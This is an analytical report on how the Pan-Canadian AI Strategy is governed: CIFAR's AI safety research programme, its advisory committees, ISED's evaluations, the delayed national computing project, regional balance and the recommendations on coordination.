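The newest joint programme is the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, which funds work on malicious uses of AI and on unintended harm. The institute is a federal body concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Rutka (2024) reported in *Federal government announces support for AI priorities* that in April 2024 the government set aside $50 million for AI safety.

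It is unclear how much of this goes to CIFAR. CIFAR's overview of the strategy gives the size of some awards but no total budget for the programme. CIFAR committed $1 million to a global AI safety initiative in February 2026 and awarded more than $1 million in March for "sociotechnical" problems, which involve people and institutions as well as software. The programme is therefore worth at least $2 million, and probably a good deal more, because CIFAR also announced a first set of safety grants in June 2025. Swensrude reported another figure of $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in AI for All. This could be new money or a renewal of the 2024 commitment, and CIFAR's share is also unknown.

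The department leads the programme and CIFAR administers it, so the government probably has more say over what researchers study than it does with the chairs. The two co-directors are Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto, who holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair through Vector, and Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal, who holds one through Mila; Amii has no co-director.

CIFAR distributes the money through several of its existing formats. The June 2025 awards were Catalyst Grants, although CIFAR does not specify in its overview whether the rules about partners were the same as in the competition at Guelph. The programme also has at least one Solution Network, on reducing AI systems' bias against dialects, whose members include Wenhu Chen of the University of Waterloo.

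CIFAR's overview also leaves out how it selects safety projects and who reviews them. This matters more than it would in a larger field because Canada has few AI safety researchers, many of them at the institutes. The people best qualified to judge a proposal will often be applicants themselves or colleagues of the applicants. Foreign reviewers and published rules on conflicts of interest would help.

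The programme's budget also understates what the strategy spends on safety, because the ordinary chair budget pays for some safety research. The department has less influence over the topics of that research. Chairs can change their topic without asking for a new grant, and people ISED interviewed cited AI safety as an example of a subject that researchers had been able to take up quickly. David Duvenaud, a Vector researcher who works on AI safety, had his chair renewed in May 2026.

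### Working together for a company

In November 2020 Roche Canada, part of the Swiss pharmaceutical group, launched an AI Centre of Excellence with Amii, Mila and the Vector Institute. It was the first centre under the strategy to combine the three institutes' expertise. The partners planned to develop AI tools to improve patients' health and reduce the cost of delivering care.

CIFAR had taken a different approach a year earlier, in September 2019, when it set up a task force on AI for health. The task force brought together people from AI and health care across the country and recommended ways to make services safer and more efficient. Roche had a commercial reason to turn such ideas into products and, unlike CIFAR, could also be a shared customer for the institutes.

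A company will choose problems that suit its business, so this model is unlikely to replace CIFAR's grants for untested research. ISED's account of the centre covers its launch and aims but gives no budget, products or results. The centre still shows that the institutes can agree to work together without a CIFAR competition that requires it.

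## How the four bodies are coordinated and where coordination fails

CIFAR's committees deal with research and the chairs. The department's evaluators found most of the coordination problems in the institutes' commercial work, the industry clusters and the computing project, which are outside CIFAR's mandate.

### The committees

In February 2018 CIFAR announced an International Scientific Advisory Committee of seven members from universities, companies and research bodies around the world (CIFAR, 2018). According to BetaKit's *CIFAR announces advisory committee overseeing national AI strategy*, the committee was to evaluate each institute's nominations for chairs and recommend appointments to CIFAR's board. The initial plan was therefore for people from outside the institutes to review nominations before CIFAR approved them. Shirley Tilghman, a former president of Princeton University, led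 the committee, and its members included Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. LeCun was only partly an outsider, because he co-directed CIFAR's programme on learning in machines and brains with Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio.

The committee continued after the first phase. ISED interviewed some of its members for the second-phase evaluation but counted them in the same group as the chairs. If some members now hold chairs, the committee is less independent than it was in 2018, but ISED may have combined the two groups for convenience. ISED does not say whether the committee still reviews nominations.

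The National Program Committee is more obscure. ISED interviewed members of the committee for both evaluations but did not explain what it decides or who appoints it. CIFAR lists Angel Chang, a Simon Fraser University researcher who holds a chair through Amii, as a member. She may sit on it as an individual researcher rather than as Amii's delegate, so her membership does not show that the institutes are entitled to seats.

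The AI safety research programme has its own council. CIFAR (2025) listed Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy at CIFAR, and Geoffrey Rockwell, who studies the ethics of technology, among the council's members. Strome also sits on the federal government's Advisory Council on AI. An early CIFAR notice about that advisory council appears to list Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton, then the chief scientific advisers of Vector and Amii, as members.

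Much of the practical coordination probably happens through these overlaps, because someone who hears about a problem on one committee can raise it on another. But this depends on particular people staying in their posts, and an adviser cannot tell an institute or a cluster to change its plans.

### Reporting to the department

The contribution agreements give the department more formal power. CIFAR must submit operating plans and annual reports, and its second-phase agreements also required an equity, diversity and inclusion strategy by March 2023, according to ISED's *Management Response and Action Plan* (2022).

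In the later evaluation, ISED found that the organisations had largely met their reporting requirements. Some performance and financial data were missing, but the evaluators could get most of them elsewhere. High turnover among the department's operational staff was a more difficult problem, because much of the strategy's coordination relies on personal contacts, and a new official will not know whom to call when two organisations' plans clash.

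Each organisation reports to the department on its own agreement. Vector does not report to Mila on the training it gives companies, for example, nor does the Digital Research Alliance report to CIFAR on computers that arrive late. Only the department receives all the reports, so only it can easily spot two organisations doing the same work.

### Two evaluations with different scopes

In 2022 the department's evaluators reported that a small CIFAR team had coordinated the institutes effectively. Their later evaluation, by contrast, described a lack of central coordination as a major gap. It would be easy to conclude that CIFAR had got worse at its job, but the two evaluations covered different things:

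| | 2022 evaluation | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2016 to March 2021 | November 2020 to March 2025 |
| Scope | The department's two agreements with CIFAR | CIFAR, the institutes, the clusters and the Digital Research Alliance |
| Interviews | 31 | 38 |
| Coordination | CIFAR's small team worked well with the institutes | Mostly informal across the strategy, with some duplicated effort |

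The AI strategy part of the 2022 evaluation mainly concerned CIFAR and the three institutes that received their strategy funding through CIFAR. The later evaluation covered ten organisations, including five industry clusters, and considered how they fitted with other federal programmes. Ten organisations form 45 possible pairs, compared with six for four organisations, and CIFAR has no authority over most of those relationships. The later evaluation did not find that CIFAR had become worse at coordinating the institutes' research.

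In the first evaluation, ISED reported that the institutes had good working relationships with CIFAR, but this finding deserves some caution. CIFAR controlled all the institutes' money from the strategy at the time, so they had a reason to be polite, even in confidential interviews. The case studies of the three institutes also relied on only three interviews with their managers.

For the later evaluation, ISED interviewed 14 executives or board members of funded organisations, 15 chairs or scientific advisers, three members of the National Program Committee and six of its own managers. Nearly all of them ran the programmes, advised on them or received money from them. The evaluators had listed bias among such interviewees as a limitation in 2022, but in the later evaluation they listed only the immaturity of some projects and the difficulty of isolating the strategy's effects.

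People who depend on a programme's funding have an obvious reason to call it essential but less reason to volunteer that it duplicates work, so their criticism is somewhat more credible than their praise. Executives may still prefer to blame the department for problems they helped cause, and ISED does not report how many people made each complaint.

The later evaluation's date is also wrong, or at least misleading. Its cover is dated January 2025, but it contains full-year figures for fiscal year 2024–25, which ended in March 2025. ISED's (2025) departmental evaluation plan, published that June, still listed the evaluation as work continued from the previous year. ISED files the finished evaluation under 2025–26, so "January 2025" may be a mistake for January 2026.

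### Duplication and confusion about CIFAR's role

Interviewees in ISED's evaluation thought the strategy's design compared well with other countries' approaches, because several smaller organisations could specialise and spread projects more evenly. They also said it led to some duplication and cost more to oversee. ISED gives no example of two organisations paying for the same thing and no estimate of the waste.

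Duplication could arise in the help offered to companies. A company could take a course at an institute, join a cluster project, apply to the National Research Council's $100 million AI Assist programme or go to its regional development agency, which may have money from a separate $200 million AI initiative. These programmes have different purposes, but each has its own staff and application process, and a small company may not know which to try.

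Support for companies has gaps as well as overlaps. The institutes mostly help with early work, such as testing whether an idea is feasible, while the clusters focus on getting products into use in particular industries. In principle, a company could move from an institute to a cluster. But some interviewees saw too little support for mid-sized and growing companies, and only a quarter of the institutes' business partners who answered ISED's surveys reported referrals to other organisations. Some of the rest may not have needed a referral, but a formal handover between institutes and clusters would be a fairly cheap improvement.

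Interviewees also described some confusion over CIFAR's mandate. CIFAR coordinates research and talent, while the department is responsible for coordinating the whole strategy. The confusion is understandable, because CIFAR ran everything in the first phase and Strome's title is still executive director of the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. But in the second phase, the government assigned only 36 percent of the $443.8 million budget to CIFAR's AI programmes. Lobbied's *Julie Crawley*, an undated copy of lobbying records, lists funding to maintain CIFAR's role "in leading the Pan-Canadian AI strategy" among the subjects of lobbying. If the entry dates from the second phase, CIFAR was describing its job more broadly than the department does.

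### The late computers

The clearest coordination failure is the $40 million computing project, officially the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment. The Digital Research Alliance was to buy three computing systems and give AI researchers, including the chairs, priority in using them. Its ordinary systems serve researchers in all fields. The work fell far behind schedule:

| Step | Planned completion | Delay |
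|---|---|---|
| Ask suppliers for information | October–December 2022 | 3 months |
| Hire staff | October–December 2022 | 12 months |
| Request bids for three systems | January–March 2023 | 12–15 months |
| Prepare the data centres | January–March 2023 | 18–24 months |
| Select the systems | April–June 2023 | 21 months |
| Allocate computing time | April–June 2023 | 18 months |

A delay of 21 months is about a third of a chair's five-year term. It was also badly timed, because large language models were rapidly increasing demand for computing. The Alliance spent nothing on the project in 2022–23 and $1.2 million in 2023–24, compared with a planned $2.9 million over the two years. More than 90 percent of the $40 million was always planned for later years, so spending was low because of both the slow schedule and the delays.

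The institutes wanted their researchers to have the machines quickly, while the Alliance and the department wanted a national process, with extra steps to ensure coordination, fairness and proper stewardship of public money. Both positions are reasonable, because a slow purchase can leave researchers with outdated equipment, and a system designed around three institutes could neglect AI researchers elsewhere. The partners also had to negotiate how to share the specialised chips, known as GPUs, which caused some of the delay.

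Interviewees' most persuasive complaint was that nobody had clearly explained the approval timelines and stewardship requirements in advance. The institutes could have planned around a slow process if they had known about it. Better communication would not have fixed suppliers' shortage of equipment, which ISED blames for the delay along with the number of organisations involved. ISED does not estimate how much of the delay each caused.

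ISED now dates the project's funding from 2022–23 to 2026–27, though it gave 2021 to 2026 in the evaluation. The later dates would give the Alliance another year to spend the money. Interviewees already regarded the project as a stopgap, and the government's much larger $2 billion computing strategy, announced in 2024, has since overtaken it. Interviewees wanted the department to apply the lessons of the project's delays to that strategy. Vector's direct contract for a computing cluster removes one intermediary but does not settle how much access researchers elsewhere should have.

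### Regional balance

The strategy's three national institutes are in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. ISED describes Canada's AI companies and laboratories as clustered in those cities and in Waterloo and Vancouver, which have no national institute. Each institute has a regional role, but ISED has also given their mandates common national elements to limit regional inequality.

Interviewees disagreed about regional disparities, but most thought the arrangement balanced local strengths with national coherence. This majority view is not very reassuring, because a university without chairs would be among the most likely to object, and ISED's interviewees for the later evaluation were mainly people already in the programme.

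The chairs partly remedy this, since researchers in British Columbia, Saskatchewan and elsewhere can hold one through a distant institute. A chair gives a professor money and colleagues, but a company in Vancouver still has no national institute in its city. CIFAR can do little about that because it does not control the institutes' commercial funding. Giving every region an institute would spread the money thinly and create more organisations to coordinate, so the present compromise seems defensible.

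### Who pays for work abroad

ISED's interviewees wanted more international partnerships so that countries could share resources and avoid duplicating work. The second phase did not properly fund these partnerships, so CIFAR and its partner institutions covered some of the cost themselves. Excluding second-phase strategy money, about 60 percent of CIFAR's income is non-federal, so provinces and private donors probably bear some of that cost.

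The Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists Strome as one of the group's Canadian members and mentions that she belongs to an OECD expert network. CIFAR also held a policy discussion with the department and the US State Department in January 2020.

According to ISED, the need for such work was not fully anticipated in the second phase. But by March 2021 the chairs had already taken part in 118 international policy consultations, against a target of five by March 2023. That figure counts the chairs' activity, not CIFAR's costs, but exceeding the target more than twentyfold two years early should have suggested that demand was growing.

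The federal Canadian AI Safety Institute now funds Canadian and international experts through CIFAR's research programme, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. These grants are for safety research and would not necessarily pay for Strome's time on an advisory group or for a meeting with another government.

### Institutes and ministers

The institutes now deal directly with the federal government on some projects, including Mila's open-source work and Amii's literacy programme. Neither project is part of running research chairs, and the direct dealings are not a sign of a quarrel with CIFAR. In July 2025, CIFAR and the institutes jointly asked the government to extend the strategy's funding.

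A minister can give one institute a task without checking whether another is already doing something similar, or whether the task will take researchers away from work that CIFAR funds. The institute has little incentive to point out either problem if the task comes with money. The department could reduce this risk by telling CIFAR and the other institutes about such plans early, without giving any of them a veto.

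Formal consultation does sometimes happen. In September 2025 the government set up an AI Strategy Task Force to gather advice for its new national plan. ISED's *AI Strategy Taskforce* lists Gail Murphy, a University of British Columbia vice-president and vice-chair of the Digital Research Alliance, among the members responsible for research and talent. The task force advised on a new strategy, which is different from managing the existing one.

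### Criticism from outside

In its *Submission to the Consultation on Canada's Renewed AI Strategy*, the Dais, a Toronto Metropolitan University policy institute outside the programme, credits the strategy with putting Canada at the forefront of generative AI. But it argues that this research leadership has not produced broad gains in innovation or productivity, and that few firms apart from large ones use AI.

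This criticism concerns the strategy's results more than its committees. Poor coordination between institutes and clusters could be part of the explanation, but so could a shortage of investment or companies' doubts about what AI would do for them. ISED found evidence of the latter two, so even a perfectly coordinated strategy might have had much the same trouble.

The later evaluation contains no separate replies from CIFAR, the institutes or the Alliance. Their executives could give their views in interviews, but ISED summarised the interviews without naming the speakers. The Alliance's side of the computing dispute is therefore hard to distinguish from ISED's.

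### Recommendations and responses

The 2022 evaluation made two recommendations, neither of them about coordination. ISED's evaluators wanted better publication data, partly because co-authors could each report the same paper, and more progress on equity and diversity. The department agreed to both and promised new performance measures by the end of 2022. It seems to have acted at least on the diversity data, because in the later evaluation ISED could report the share of chairs from underrepresented groups for 2023–24 but had no figure for the two previous years.

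The later evaluation led to three recommendations, all for the department:

- Find ways to improve coordination among the parts of the strategy and with the department's other AI programmes.
- Strengthen coordination on computing, clarify the Alliance's processes and timelines for agreements with its partners, and apply the lessons to future computing projects.
- Look for ways to give CIFAR specific support for international partnerships.

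The recommendations rightly assign responsibility to officials, since CIFAR cannot coordinate organisations it does not fund. But they are rather weak, because in each case the evaluators asked officials to "explore" options and did not propose a joint committee, a deadline or a sum of money. Clearer timelines for computing agreements would be the easiest change to check.

It is unclear how the department responded. Its list of evaluations shows no action plan for the later evaluation, but it also omits the 2022 action plan, which does exist. The government has since taken up some of the same subjects. ISED made partnerships and global alliances a pillar of AI for All, though this is not a budget for CIFAR's international work. The department's June 2025 plan scheduled an evaluation of its AI computing programmes for 2028–29 and one of the Canadian AI Safety Institute for 2029–30.
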